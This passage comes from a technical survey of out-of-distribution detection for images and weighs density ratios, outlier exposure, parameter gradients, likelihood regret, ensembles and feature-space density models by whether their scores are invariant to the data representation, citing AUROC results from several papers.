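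Bhavishya and colleagues tested how sensitive their results were to several choices. Retraining from a different random start preserved 88% to 93% of the lowest-density 0.1% of collisions. The overlap stayed above 70% in further tests, including one that compared the flow with and without the angle encoding. They also scored each collision by the density of the point the flow maps it to, which is a density score in another representation. The rank correlation with the original score exceeded 0.99. So some changes of representation have only modest effects on these data. These checks did not include a logarithmic scale for masses or momenta, which accounted for most of the difference in the LHC Olympics experiment.

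Given the retraining figures, random variation between training runs seems unlikely to explain an overlap as low as 20% in that experiment. The comparison is rough because the data and the flows differ.

### Outlier exposure

For images, people often train a detector on the familiar photographs together with a large collection of other photographs. The best-known version is outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe it as training an ordinary classifier to name the classes of the familiar photographs and to give every class the same probability on the other photographs. At test time, an image is suspicious if its largest class probability is low.

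This looks quite different from a density ratio, but Bitterwolf and colleagues show that the two are closely related. Let r(x) be the probability that x is familiar rather than a training outlier, let K be the number of classes, and let c(x) be the largest class probability that an ideal classifier would give x if x were known to be familiar. With unlimited data and capacity, the score from outlier exposure is

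r(x) · (c(x) − 1/K) + 1/K

The probability r(x) rises with the density ratio, so it gives the same ranking. c(x) indicates how clearly the image belongs to one class. With ten classes, for example, an image with r = 0.5 that clearly shows a dog scores 0.55, while an image with r = 0.9 that could equally be a dog or a horse scores 0.46. Outlier exposure therefore ranks the second image as more anomalous, although the density ratio would rank it as less anomalous.

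They derive the ideal scores of several other methods:

- Some detectors add an extra class for outliers. One minus the probability of that class is r(x). The largest probability among the ordinary classes is r(x) · c(x).
- Energy-based detectors combine the classifier's raw outputs into one number, called the energy, and train it to be low on familiar images and high on outliers. The ideal result ranks images by r(x).
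- A ratio of two fitted densities, such as the one Ren and colleagues computed, also ranks images by r(x), with corrupted images as the outliers.

All these scores are therefore built from r(x) and c(x), neither of which depends on the representation. This follows for r(x) from the derivation above, and for c(x) from Bayes' theorem, because class probabilities are also ratios of densities at the same point.

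#### How the detectors compare

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested these methods with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and OpenImages, a large photograph collection, as the training outliers. The figures below are the percentages of outliers each detector accepts when set to accept 95% of familiar images, so lower is better. The average covers seven kinds of outlier, including artificial noise, that none of the detectors had trained on.

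| Detector | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, no outliers | 47.9 | 60.4 | 53.0 |
| Familiar-or-outlier classifier | 6.2 | 83.8 | 23.5 |
| The same, sharing a network with the class labels | 4.7 | 77.5 | 19.6 |
| Shared network, scored by r · c | 8.6 | 58.8 | 16.0 |
| Energy-based | 10.4 | 65.6 | 18.6 |
| Outlier exposure | 9.6 | 54.1 | 15.2 |

The second row is the purest form of the density ratio, a classifier that only separates familiar images from outliers. It detects most house numbers, but on CIFAR-100 it does worse than an ordinary classifier that never trained on outliers. It accepted none of the OpenImages test photographs, so it isn't a weak classifier, but it accepted 66% of images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This may be because it partly learned to recognise how each collection had been shrunk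 and processed, which would separate CIFAR-10 from OpenImages but not from CIFAR-100.

Using class information as well reduced this problem. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the four main methods using both outliers and labels accepted 18% to 20% of outliers on average across five combinations of training data, compared with 61% for an ordinary classifier. They conclude that the methods differ little and that none is clearly best.

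Their equivalences hold only for ideal classifiers. This can matter a lot in practice. For example, Ren and colleagues' ratio of fitted densities detected images of house numbers far better than their classifier did.

### Outliers unlike the training sample

Training a classifier requires samples of outliers, which creates some practical problems. Many earlier detectors used 80 Million Tiny Images, but its creators withdrew the dataset after other researchers found offensive images in it. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore used OpenImages in their main experiments.

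A more fundamental problem is that little evidence supports the classifier's output where neither sample has data. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis, 2025) illustrates this with two normal distributions of variance 1, centred at −0.4 and 0.4. An ordinary classifier trained on samples from them becomes more confident with distance from their midpoint, even where it had almost no training data.

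The confidence happens to be correct in this example, though they call it overconfidence. The log-ratio of the two distributions is exactly 0.8x, so the density at x = 6 is about 120 times as high under one as under the other. The objection is that the training data couldn't have established this. If real outliers differ from the training outliers, the same confident extrapolation can be badly wrong.

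Hölle and colleagues wanted to detect unknown objects on roads. They pasted objects from another photograph collection into street scenes and trained a small classifier to identify the pasted regions. Its inputs were features computed by DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network. For each region, the classifier outputs two non-negative amounts of evidence, e₁ for a pasted object and e₀ for a familiar one, and the estimated ratio is

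(e₁ + 1)/(e₀ + 1)

When there is little evidence either way, the estimated ratio is close to 1. Training also penalises evidence for the wrong answer. An object unlike anything in either sample should therefore get a moderate score instead of an extreme one, although a low enough threshold would still flag it.

Averaged over five road-scene benchmarks, this method falsely flagged 2.5% of familiar pixels when it detected 95% of unknown ones, compared with 4.4% for a standard classifier with the same architecture and training data. The largest improvement was on a set of real obstacles, such as boxes and pallets, where false alarms fell from 6.6% to 1.2%. These obstacles differ substantially from the pasted objects, so one would expect the largest gain there if the method reduces harmful extrapolation. The method still needs suitable training outliers.

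### Distributions that hardly overlap

A classifier can also estimate the ratio badly because its task is too easy. Suppose the in-distribution is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the background is normal with mean 10 and variance 1. The true log-ratio is 50 − 10x. With 10,000 samples from each, all the in-distribution samples will probably lie below 5 and all the background samples above it. A classifier whose log-ratio is 100 − 20x separates them just as well and has a lower training loss, because it is more confident about every sample. But at x = 0 it overstates the log-ratio by 50. Whenever the samples don't overlap, making a classifier that separates them steeper will keep lowering the loss.

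This error doesn't change the ranking in one dimension, but it can with images, because many features may separate the two samples and the classifier needs only one of them. For instance, a classifier can tell photographs from static just by checking whether neighbouring pixels have similar colours. A classifier that learned only this would accept any smooth picture, including a blank frame.

Telescoping estimators, which Rhodes and colleagues introduced in 2020, divide the problem into easier steps. They place intermediate distributions between the in-distribution p₀ and the background pₘ, train a classifier for each neighbouring pair, and multiply the ratios:

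p₀/pₘ = (p₀/p₁) · (p₁/p₂) · … · (pₘ₋₁/pₘ)

In the example, the intermediate distributions could be normal with means 2, 4, 6 and 8. Each neighbouring pair overlaps enough that the best classifier has an AUROC of only 0.92, so an infinitely steep curve no longer minimises the loss. The five log-ratios add up to the correct total, 50 − 10x. Each step is easier to learn, but scoring x = 0 still requires some extrapolation, because it uses the ratio between the distributions centred at 8 and 10, and the classifier for that pair had no training data near 0.

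Taking ever smaller steps turns the sum of log-ratios into an integral. If p_t moves smoothly from the background at t = 0 to the in-distribution at t = 1, the log of the density ratio is

log(p₁(x)/p₀(x)) = ∫ ∂/∂t log p_t(x) dt, from t = 0 to t = 1

The quantity inside the integral, called the time score, is the rate at which the log-density at a fixed point changes along the path. For a given path, it doesn't depend on how the data is represented, unlike the data gradient. A reparameterisation subtracts the same log |det J| from the log-density at every t, so this term disappears when we differentiate with respect to t.

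A network can learn the time score, but computing the integral usually requires running the network at many values of t. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by approximating the time score as a sum of terms h_k(x) · g_k(t), where each g_k is a fixed bump in t whose integral is known beforehand. The network runs once to produce all the h_k(x), and a weighted sum of these gives the log-ratio.

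Many standard families of functions would not work for this because they include a constant and their members are mutually orthogonal. Every other function in such a family integrates to zero, so only the constant term would contribute to the result. Chen and colleagues therefore use overlapping, non-orthogonal functions. On tabular datasets, their method was up to 68 times as fast as methods that run the network 75 times, with competitive accuracy. They also report competitive AUROCs for detecting unfamiliar images that closely resemble the familiar ones.

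Their theory assumes that every density along the path stays above a positive constant at every input. It therefore doesn't cover pairs of distributions with disjoint supports, and Zhang and colleagues think of CIFAR-10 and SVHN as such a pair.

### The ideal ratio and the trained network

Telescoping also shows that the estimate of a ratio can depend on the representation even when the true ratio doesn't. The intermediate distributions can be made by blending familiar and background images, and blending two images in RGB gives a different result from blending them in HSV. This difference wouldn't matter if every ratio were estimated perfectly, because the intermediate densities cancel, but imperfect estimates can have different errors when the intermediate distributions change.

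A similar effect occurs with a single classifier. In the experiment with normal distributions, the log-ratio in the original coordinates is x₁ + x₂ − 1, which even the simplest classifier can represent. After the tanh map, the inputs x = 1 and x = 2 become 0.9951 and 0.9993, so the network has to respond strongly to tiny differences. After the CDF map, the data lie in a square, and the log-ratio rises or falls without limit near its edges. The classifier used by Kasieczka and colleagues coped with both maps, but it had six layers and only two inputs. A smaller network, or the same one trained on less data, might have failed.

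They note that likelihood ratios are formally invariant, but that a good choice of coordinates may still help in practice. Standardising the inputs, for example, is often essential for training a network well, even though it doesn't change the ideal ratio. For images, the choice of colour space can also matter. A convolutional network works best when similar colours have similar numbers, but in HSV two similar reds can have hues at opposite ends of the scale, and two nearly identical greys can have very different hues.

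As with fitted densities, these differences arise only in training. A new network trained on HSV files estimates the same ratio as one trained on RGB files, but estimating it equally well may require more data or a different architecture.

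## Invariant scores drawn from the model itself

A classifier needs background samples to learn a density ratio. Some detectors need neither outliers nor a second dataset, because they compare two versions of one trained model.

Let p^θ be the density under a network with parameters θ, and let θ′ be another setting of the parameters. A reparameterisation f subtracts log |det J_f(x)| from both log-densities, because this term doesn't depend on the parameters. The difference between them therefore stays the same:

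log p_Y^θ′(f(x)) − log p_Y^θ(f(x)) = log p_X^θ′(x) − log p_X^θ(x)

This score is a density ratio in which one version of the model serves as the background for the other. The earlier proof that an invariant score must be constant doesn't apply, because this score uses more than one distribution.

### Parameter gradients

The two versions can be arbitrarily close together. For a single parameter, the parameter gradient is

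∂/∂θ log p^θ(x) = limit of (1/ε) · log( p^(θ+ε)(x) / p^θ(x) ) as ε shrinks to zero

The expression inside the limit contains a density ratio, so the gradient is the same in every representation. Dauncey and colleagues prove this for any number of parameters (their Proposition 1) by differentiating the change-of-variables formula with respect to θ. The volume term disappears because it doesn't contain θ.

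In the running example, let X be normal with mean θ and variance 1, where training has set θ to 0, and let Y = exp(−X). The log-density of X is −(x − θ)²/2 plus a constant, and the log-density of Y is the same expression plus x. Both have derivative x with respect to θ at θ = 0, whereas the data gradient changes from −x for X to (x − 1) · exp(x) for Y.

The squared length of the gradient vector g also measures how fast the model would adapt to the input x. If we train the network on x alone for one small step of size η in the direction of g, the log-density at x rises by about η‖g‖². Dauncey and colleagues compare this to linear regression, where adding an outlier to the data and refitting can move the line a long way. They expect unfamiliar inputs to have longer gradients because training has already adapted the network to familiar ones.

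### From gradients to a detector

The plain length ‖g‖ turns out to be a poor summary. Gradients in different layers of a network can differ in size by orders of magnitude, so a few layers dominate the total. A better measure is the Fisher norm:

‖g‖²_F = gᵀ F⁻¹ g

F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of g · gᵀ over samples from the model. It has one entry for each pair of parameters, and dividing by it gives more weight to parameters whose gradients are normally small. ‖g‖²_F is called Rao's score statistic. In the running example F is 1, so the statistic is x². A threshold that accepts 95% of the distribution flags x = 3 and accepts x = −1.8 in both X and Y.

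The Fisher information matrix F is too large to compute for a real network. Dauncey and colleagues' Glow has about 44 million parameters, so F would take up about 7,700 terabytes. They estimated small parts of it from 1,024 samples and found that diagonal entries were on average about five times as large as the others. They therefore treat F within each layer as a multiple of the identity matrix, which reduces the Fisher norm to the Euclidean length, up to a constant. This approximation is rough because a layer with 10,000 weights has 9,999 off-diagonal entries for every diagonal one, and their combined effect could matter.

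The detector then works as follows:

1. Compute the input's log-density and its gradient with respect to all the parameters.
2. Record the squared length of the gradient in each layer. Their Glow has 1,353 layers and their diffusion model has 276.
3. Do the same for some held-out familiar inputs, and fit a separate normal distribution to the logarithm of each layer's value.
4. Multiply the fitted densities for the new input, and flag the input if the product is low.

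The logarithm has a theoretical justification. If the approximations hold, each squared length is proportional to a chi-square variable with many degrees of freedom, and the logarithm of such a variable is close to normal. Multiplying the densities assumes that the layers are independent, but adjacent layers were strongly correlated. The correlation faded quickly with distance between layers.

### Results against typicality

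Dauncey and colleagues trained models on house numbers, celebrity faces, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and small ImageNet photographs, and tested each model on the other four collections. This gives 20 pairs of datasets. The table averages their AUROCs over all the pairs:

| Model | Images per test | Typicality | Layer-wise gradients | Pairs where gradients did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 1 | 0.726 | 0.852 | 17 |
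| Glow | 5 | 0.845 | 0.969 | 15 |
| Diffusion | 1 | 0.704 | 0.726 | 10 |
| Diffusion | 5 | 0.813 | 0.879 | 11 |
| VAE | 1 | 0.500 | 0.542 | 15 |

The tests with five images assume that all five are familiar or all five are unfamiliar, which a user often can't guarantee.

With Glow, the gradients clearly outperformed typicality on average. When the model was trained on traffic signs, they detected single house numbers with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.347 for typicality. But on the standard test of CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the gradients were only slightly ahead, at 0.875 to 0.860. With the diffusion model, they did much worse than typicality on that test, at 0.557 to 0.901. Neither method worked well with the VAE, which also generated poor images, and Dauncey and colleagues suspect that a detector's performance depends mainly on how well its model has captured the data.

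Some of the failures may also be weak evidence against the method. Both scores did worse than chance at detecting CIFAR-10 images as out-of-distribution with a Glow trained on ImageNet, but Dauncey and colleagues doubt that a meaningful boundary exists between the two datasets.

The detector needs one backward pass through the network for each input. That takes little compute for Glow, but a diffusion model's full bound takes a thousand denoising steps, and computing it with its gradient took about a minute per image, so Dauncey and colleagues scored only the final denoising step, which needs a single pass.

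### How far the invariance goes

As with ratios of fitted densities, the invariance holds when a trained model is carried over to a new representation, but not when a new network is trained in that representation. Retraining also changes the distributions near the fitted one, and the gradient depends on them.

The running example shows that the nearby distributions matter even when the fitted distribution stays the same. The parameter θ above shifts x. A person working in Y might instead choose a parameter that shifts y. At θ = 0, the two models give exactly the same distribution, but their score statistics differ:

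| x | Parameter shifts x | Parameter shifts y |
|---|---|---|
| −1.8 | 3.24 | 0.014 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.068 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 109 |

The first model ranks x = −1.8 as more anomalous than x = 0, and the second does the opposite. Each column stays the same if we convert both the data and the model, so both scores are invariant in the sense of Proposition 1. The preference for X or Y is now part of the model's design. Dauncey and colleagues similarly warn that a network's parameters often encode assumptions about which data points are close together.

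The same model can be written with different parameters, and rescaling a single weight can change which of two inputs has the longer parameter gradient, just as rescaling a coordinate can for the data gradient. The Fisher norm is unaffected by such rescaling. If we rewrite the model so that one weight is twice as large but has the same effect, the gradient for that weight halves and its diagonal entry in F falls to a quarter, which exactly offsets the change in the squared gradient. The full Fisher norm stays the same under any smooth invertible reparameterization.

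The layer-wise lengths have a weaker form of this protection. Dauncey and colleagues prove that multiplying all the weights of a layer by one constant leaves their score unchanged, because every log-length in that layer and the fitted mean shift by the same amount. Multiplying individual weights by different constants can change the score.

The last step of the method again fits a density, but over gradient lengths instead of pixels. Using the lengths instead of their logarithms would divide the density by the product of the lengths. With 1,353 layers, doubling every length would then lower an input's density by an extra factor of 2^1353. An image still gets the same score in RGB and HSV, provided the model is carried over, but the score depends on the scale chosen for the features.

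One could avoid that choice by computing a two-sided tail probability for each layer and combining them. As in the one-dimensional case, exact tail probabilities don't change if we rescale a feature with an increasing function. Dauncey and colleagues tried a version of this with tail probabilities from a normal distribution. For single images with Glow, the average AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.790.

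### Combining the gradient with typicality

*Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues, 2022) computes one score statistic for the whole network, using a diagonal approximation to F. It combines this statistic with the typicality score because each can detect outliers that the other misses.

They show this with a normal distribution in D dimensions whose mean is the only parameter. For one input at a distance r from the centre, the score statistic is r². This is zero at the centre, so the score statistic misses an outlier there, whereas typicality catches it if D is large. Typicality misses two outliers whose coordinates are all positive but otherwise normal, because each lies at a typical distance from the centre. The score statistic detects the pair because their gradients point in similar directions and add up.

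The first blind spot comes from the choice of parameter. If the parameter is the standard deviation instead of the mean, the score statistic becomes (r² − D)²/(2D), which ranks inputs exactly as typicality does in these coordinates. Unlike typicality, the statistic gives the same ranking in every other representation. So a suitable parameter can give an invariant form of typicality, at least for this distribution.

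To combine the tests, Bergamin and colleagues turn each score into a p-value, the fraction of held-out familiar inputs that score at least as high. They then use Fisher's method, which adds up −2 · log(p). Two p-values of 0.05, for example, give a total of 12.0. If the tests are independent, familiar inputs reach that total only 1.7% of the time. Here are some of their AUROCs for single images:

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Model | Typicality | Score statistic | Combined |
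|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | PixelCNN++ | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.937 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | Glow | 0.699 | 0.875 | 0.884 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | PixelCNN++ | 0.650 | 0.707 | 0.730 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Glow | 0.862 | 0.766 | 0.861 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Glow | 0.551 | 0.569 | 0.578 |

Combining typicality with the gradient is a sensible hedge, but typicality depends on the representation, so the combined score does too. With Glow on house numbers, typicality is also a better detector than the gradient, and adding the gradient to it doesn't help.

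Training details also affected the results. Switching the optimiser for the FashionMNIST Glow from Adam to RMSProp lowered typicality's AUROC from 0.699 to 0.481, although the two models fitted the test data about equally well.

The main drawback is that the detector needs a separate gradient for each input, while standard software sums the gradients over a batch. Bergamin and colleagues processed images one at a time, though faster libraries exist.

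### Likelihood regret

A gradient describes a single small step, but one can also let the model adapt fully to the input and measure the total improvement. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, do this with VAEs. A VAE has an encoder, which infers the hidden variables z from an image, and a decoder, which generates an image from z. The lower bound on the log-density is

bound(x) = average of log( p(x|z) · p(z) / q(z|x) )

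The average is over values of z drawn from the encoder's distribution, q(z|x), and p(x|z) is the decoder's distribution. Xiao and colleagues keep the decoder fixed, re-optimise the encoder for the one image, and subtract the original bound from the new one. A large difference, called the regret, indicates an outlier.

The volume factor cancels in bounds as it does in exact densities. Only p(x|z) is a density over images, and a reparameterisation divides it by the same |det J| whatever z is. Both bounds therefore fall by log |det J|, and their difference stays the same. (Dauncey and colleagues word one of their propositions as if the bound itself were invariant, but their proof derives this same shift and shows only that the bound's gradient is.)

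The difference also contains no information about the density. A standard identity says that

bound(x) = log p(x) − D( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) )

where p(z|x) is the correct distribution of the hidden variables given the image. Subtracting one bound from another cancels log p(x) and leaves a difference between two divergences. The regret therefore measures how badly the original encoder inferred the hidden variables. If the encoder had already found the best available answer for every possible image, the regret would always be zero, so the method relies on encoders doing worse on unfamiliar images.

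Restricting the change to the encoder is essential. The table gives AUROCs for a VAE trained on CIFAR-10:

| Unfamiliar data | Density score | Regret, encoder only | Regret, encoder and decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.193 | 0.875 | 0.195 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.494 | 0.691 | 0.468 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.465 | 0.714 | 0.488 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.002 |
| Constant colour | 0.258 | 0.974 | 0.322 |

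On the three collections of real images, refitting the whole model gives almost the same result as the density score. A simple explanation is that these VAEs assign probability masses to pixel levels, so a model free to fit one image perfectly could give it a mass close to 1. The log-mass after refitting would then be near zero for every image, and subtracting the original log-mass would leave the density score with its sign reversed. Random noise is an exception, probably because the optimisation can't fit it well in a limited number of steps.

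With the same VAE, the ratio to an external background network trained on corrupted images had an AUROC of only 0.265 on house numbers. Using PNG file sizes as the external background instead gave 0.912 on house numbers but only 0.032 on random noise. Regret was less accurate than the PNG ratio on house numbers, but it did not fail completely on any of the outliers tested.

Computing the regret took less than 0.3 seconds per image, about as long as a careful estimate of the density. But the optimisation must run separately for each image, so the amount of computation grows with the size of the encoder and the number of images.

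### Levels of a hierarchical autoencoder

*Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (Havtorn et al., 2021) avoids that optimisation by using a VAE with several levels of hidden variables. The lowest level mostly records details such as edges, and higher levels record more general features. A model trained on FashionMNIST can reconstruct handwritten digits well when it infers every level from the image, because digits and clothes share many low-level details. As more of the lower levels are instead filled in from the distribution learned in training, the reconstructions look more like clothes.

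Their score is the ordinary bound minus a second bound, which takes the lowest k levels from the model's expectations instead of from the image. Both are bounds on the same log p(x), so log p(x) cancels again, along with the volume factor. With a deep autoencoder called BIVA trained on CIFAR-10, the averages in bits per dimension for k = 2 were:

| Test images | Ordinary bound | Second bound | Difference |
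|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 19.7 | 16.2 |
| SVHN | 2.35 | 25.1 | 22.8 |

The ordinary bound is higher for the house numbers, but it falls much more for them when the model has to predict their details. The score's AUROC was 0.891 with BIVA and 0.811 with a simpler four-level autoencoder, while the ratio to a compressed file's size reached 0.833 with the simpler model. For MNIST digits against FashionMNIST, the score's AUROC was up to 0.984.

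These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Havtorn and colleagues report the value of k that worked best on each set of outliers. In practice, they suggest computing the score at every k and flagging an input if any score is unusual. The choice of which levels to replace does assume something about the outliers, although they present the method as free of such assumptions. They acknowledge that it would probably fail on outliers that differ only in low-level details.

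The method needs only one model and roughly one pass through it per level, and it can process images in batches. The designer must also choose how to divide the hidden variables among the levels, which *Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs* (2025) treats as a trade-off between attenuating and retaining information.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

Two versions of a model can also come from separate training runs. If several networks assign log-densities ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on to the same input, a reparameterisation subtracts the same log |det J| from all of them. Their average changes by that amount, but their variance doesn't, because it depends only on the differences between them.

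Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, use both quantities. Their score, the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC), is

WAIC(x) = average of log p(x) − variance of log p(x)

A low score indicates an outlier. The second term lowers the score for inputs on which the networks' outputs differ. The score changes with the representation because the first term does.

For instance, suppose an ensemble contains two normal distributions with variance 1, centred at −0.1 and 0.1. Leaving out a constant that is the same everywhere, the scores are:

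| x | Variance in X and Y | WAIC in X | WAIC in Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.8 | 0.03 | −1.66 | −3.46 |
| 3 | 0.09 | −4.60 | −1.60 |

The variance ranks x = 3 as the more anomalous in both representations, while WAIC does so only in X.

For images, the variance can outweigh the average. If the log-densities of CIFAR-sized images differ between networks by a standard deviation of 0.01 bits per dimension, the variance (calculated in nats for the whole image) lowers WAIC by the equivalent of 0.21 bits per dimension. A standard deviation of 0.05 lowers it by 5.3, which is more than the spread Dauncey and colleagues found between RGB and HSV. So in practice WAIC may be nearly invariant when the networks disagree strongly about the outliers, and close to an ordinary density score when they don't.

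Choi and colleagues trained five Glows on CIFAR-10. WAIC separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.075 for a single Glow. This puzzled them because in a simple simulation WAIC, like density, was highest at the centre of a normal distribution. Nalisnick and colleagues had found that averaging five Glows hardly changed the gap between the two datasets, so the variance term probably accounts for the improvement. Choi and colleagues did not report image results for the variance alone, which would have tested this directly.

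The success doesn't carry over reliably to other models. Havtorn and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.628 for a WAIC ensemble of five PixelCNNs on the same pair of datasets. Similar networks may also agree about unfamiliar images because they share the same errors. Schirrmeister and colleagues found that Glows trained on quite different collections rank images in nearly the same order. An ensemble of five also takes five times as much compute to train and run as one model.

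### Local intrinsic dimension

Kamkari and colleagues (2024) use a different property of the model, the local intrinsic dimension. This is the number of independent directions in which data vary near a point. Points on a curve have dimension 1 and points on a surface have dimension 2, however many coordinates record them. Data with few directions of variation occupy little volume, so a model can give them a high density but hardly any probability. A high density with a low dimension is therefore a sign of an outlier that the density alone would miss.

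Dimension is invariant without any subtraction, because a smooth invertible map turns a curve into a curve and a surface into a surface. It is also compatible with the proof about constant scores, which assumed a positive density throughout a region, because dimension is the same at every point of such a region. Dimension can distinguish points only if the distribution is confined to lower-dimensional sets in some places than in others.

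A Glow model gives every image a positive density, so the exact dimension under the model is 3,072 everywhere. A useful estimate has to ignore directions with very little variation, which requires a threshold and hence a scale. With a threshold of 0.01, a ribbon of data 1 unit long and 0.001 units wide counts as one-dimensional, but if we stretch its width by a factor of 100, it counts as two-dimensional.

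Colour conversions can have the same effect. For a nearly grey pixel with a gap of 0.01 between its largest and smallest channels, changing the middle channel by 0.002 moves the hue by 0.033. With a threshold of 0.01, this variation would count in HSV but not in RGB. Even a linear map, which preserves the density ranking, can change the estimate.

Calculating the dimension can also take a lot of compute. A direct method for a flow measures how the output image responds to each of the flow's 3,072 inputs, which requires thousands of derivatives per image, though approximations can reduce this. Kamkari and colleagues also combine the dimension with the model's density, so their detector would still depend on the representation even if the dimension estimate were exact.

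## Choosing the representation instead of the denominator

Density ratios and parameter gradients are ways to make the representation irrelevant. One can instead accept that density depends on the representation, and look for a representation in which low density means that an input is unfamiliar. In practice, this usually means replacing pixels with features, the numbers that a trained network (the encoder) computes from an image in one of its last layers. If the encoder takes RGB pixels as input, someone with HSV files has to convert them to RGB first, and then gets the same score as someone who started with RGB. The score still depends on which encoder is used.

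### When density is the best possible score

*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) gives a condition under which no detector can have a higher AUROC than one that scores points by p, the density of familiar data. The condition is that q, the density of the outliers, is constant wherever familiar data occur. The ratio p/q then ranks points exactly as p does, and that ranking is optimal by the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

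A uniform q is sufficient but not necessary, because the density score matches the ratio whenever p/q is an increasing function of p alone. For instance, if q is proportional to the square root of p, then p/q is too, so it rises with p. If the familiar data are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, these outliers are normal with mean 0 and variance 2.

Even the best possible score has an AUROC of only 0.61 in this example, because the two distributions overlap so much. If q is proportional to p² instead, the outliers have variance ½ and p/q falls as p rises. The density score then ranks every pair of points in the wrong order, and its AUROC is 0.39.

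Whether the condition holds depends on the representation. For example, if the outliers have variance 2, it fails when X is converted to Y = exp(−X), because x = 0 and x = 2 then have the same familiar density but different density ratios.

Järve and colleagues suspect that some transformation always makes the outliers uniform, and leave this for future work. The Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement can do this, but building it requires knowing the outlier distribution, and anyone who knows that could compute the density ratio directly. In practice, the question is whether encoders trained for other purposes happen to make the outliers nearly uniform.

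### From pixels to features

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) reported an encouraging early test of this in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*. They first examined why pixels work badly for RealNVP, a normalising flow that transforms part of an image at a time using predictions from the rest. Better predictions give the image a higher density. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a flow trained on pictures of clothing can also predict the missing pixels of a handwritten digit.

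Hiding the neighbouring pixels wasn't enough to stop this. When each layer had to predict one half of the image from the other, later layers still reconstructed the digits almost perfectly, because earlier layers had stored information about one half in the other. Adding a narrow layer to the prediction networks worked better. With this change, clothing received a higher density than digits, although a flow trained on celebrity faces still gave house numbers a slightly higher density than faces.

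They then trained RealNVP on 1,792 features from EfficientNet, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs. These are the AUROCs of the density score:

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Pixels | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces | SVHN | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| Celebrity faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 0.560 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |

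The features have more than half as many dimensions as the pixels, so the lower dimension probably doesn't explain the improvement. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) later fitted flows to the features of ordinary, unmodified classifiers and reported state-of-the-art detection.

### A diffusion model on a classifier's features

Järve and colleagues used a strong density model to test whether earlier failures came from the pixels or from the density models. They standardised 512 features from ResNet-18 classifiers supplied with OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, and trained a diffusion model on them. They then followed a deterministic version of the denoising process to compute the log-density itself, up to numerical error, rather than the usual lower bound.

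The AUROC was 0.869 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, and 0.731 with the two swapped. On images of house numbers, the CIFAR-10 detector averaged 0.933 across its runs, while pixel densities usually score below 0.1.

The next table compares it with a simple baseline that fits a separate normal distribution to each of the same features, and with six leading detectors that use the same classifiers. "Near" outliers resemble the familiar images more closely than "far" ones do.

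| Familiar data | Outliers | Diffusion density | Simple normal | Best of six others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.873 | 0.692 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.917 | 0.754 | 0.935 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.762 | 0.705 | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.794 | 0.672 | 0.829 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 0.522 | 0.709 | 0.837 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 0.638 | 0.772 | 0.939 |

No single method achieves all six values in the last column, so it is a demanding comparison. On the CIFAR datasets, the density score is a few points behind. On ImageNet-200, a set of photographs in 200 classes, it is close to chance for near outliers and worse than the simple normal distribution. Järve and colleagues suspect that their model was too small or badly tuned for 200 classes. They may be right, but that would mean good features don't guarantee a good density score, even with a kind of model chosen for its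 accuracy.

### Larger encoders

In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with larger encoders. They used ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as the familiar data and averaged AUROCs over four sets of outliers. They compared the diffusion density with two other scores that need no labels. One is the distance to the nearest training features. The other, Residual, measures how far a feature vector lies outside the directions in which the training features vary most.

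| Encoder | Encoder's training data | Diffusion density | Nearest neighbours | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | ImageNet-1K, no labels | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.655 |
| DINO | ImageNet-1K, no labels | 0.872 | 0.873 | 0.900 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million images, no labels | 0.932 | 0.931 | 0.922 |
| ViT | ImageNet-21K, labels | 0.952 | 0.925 | 0.927 |
| ResNet-50d | ImageNet-21K, labels | 0.832 | 0.897 | 0.867 |

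Also giving the diffusion model the class predicted by the ViT classifier raised the AUROC to 0.964, just ahead of the best competing method at 0.962. Training the density model took about 12 minutes on one graphics card, and the trained model could score the features of 1,500 images per second.

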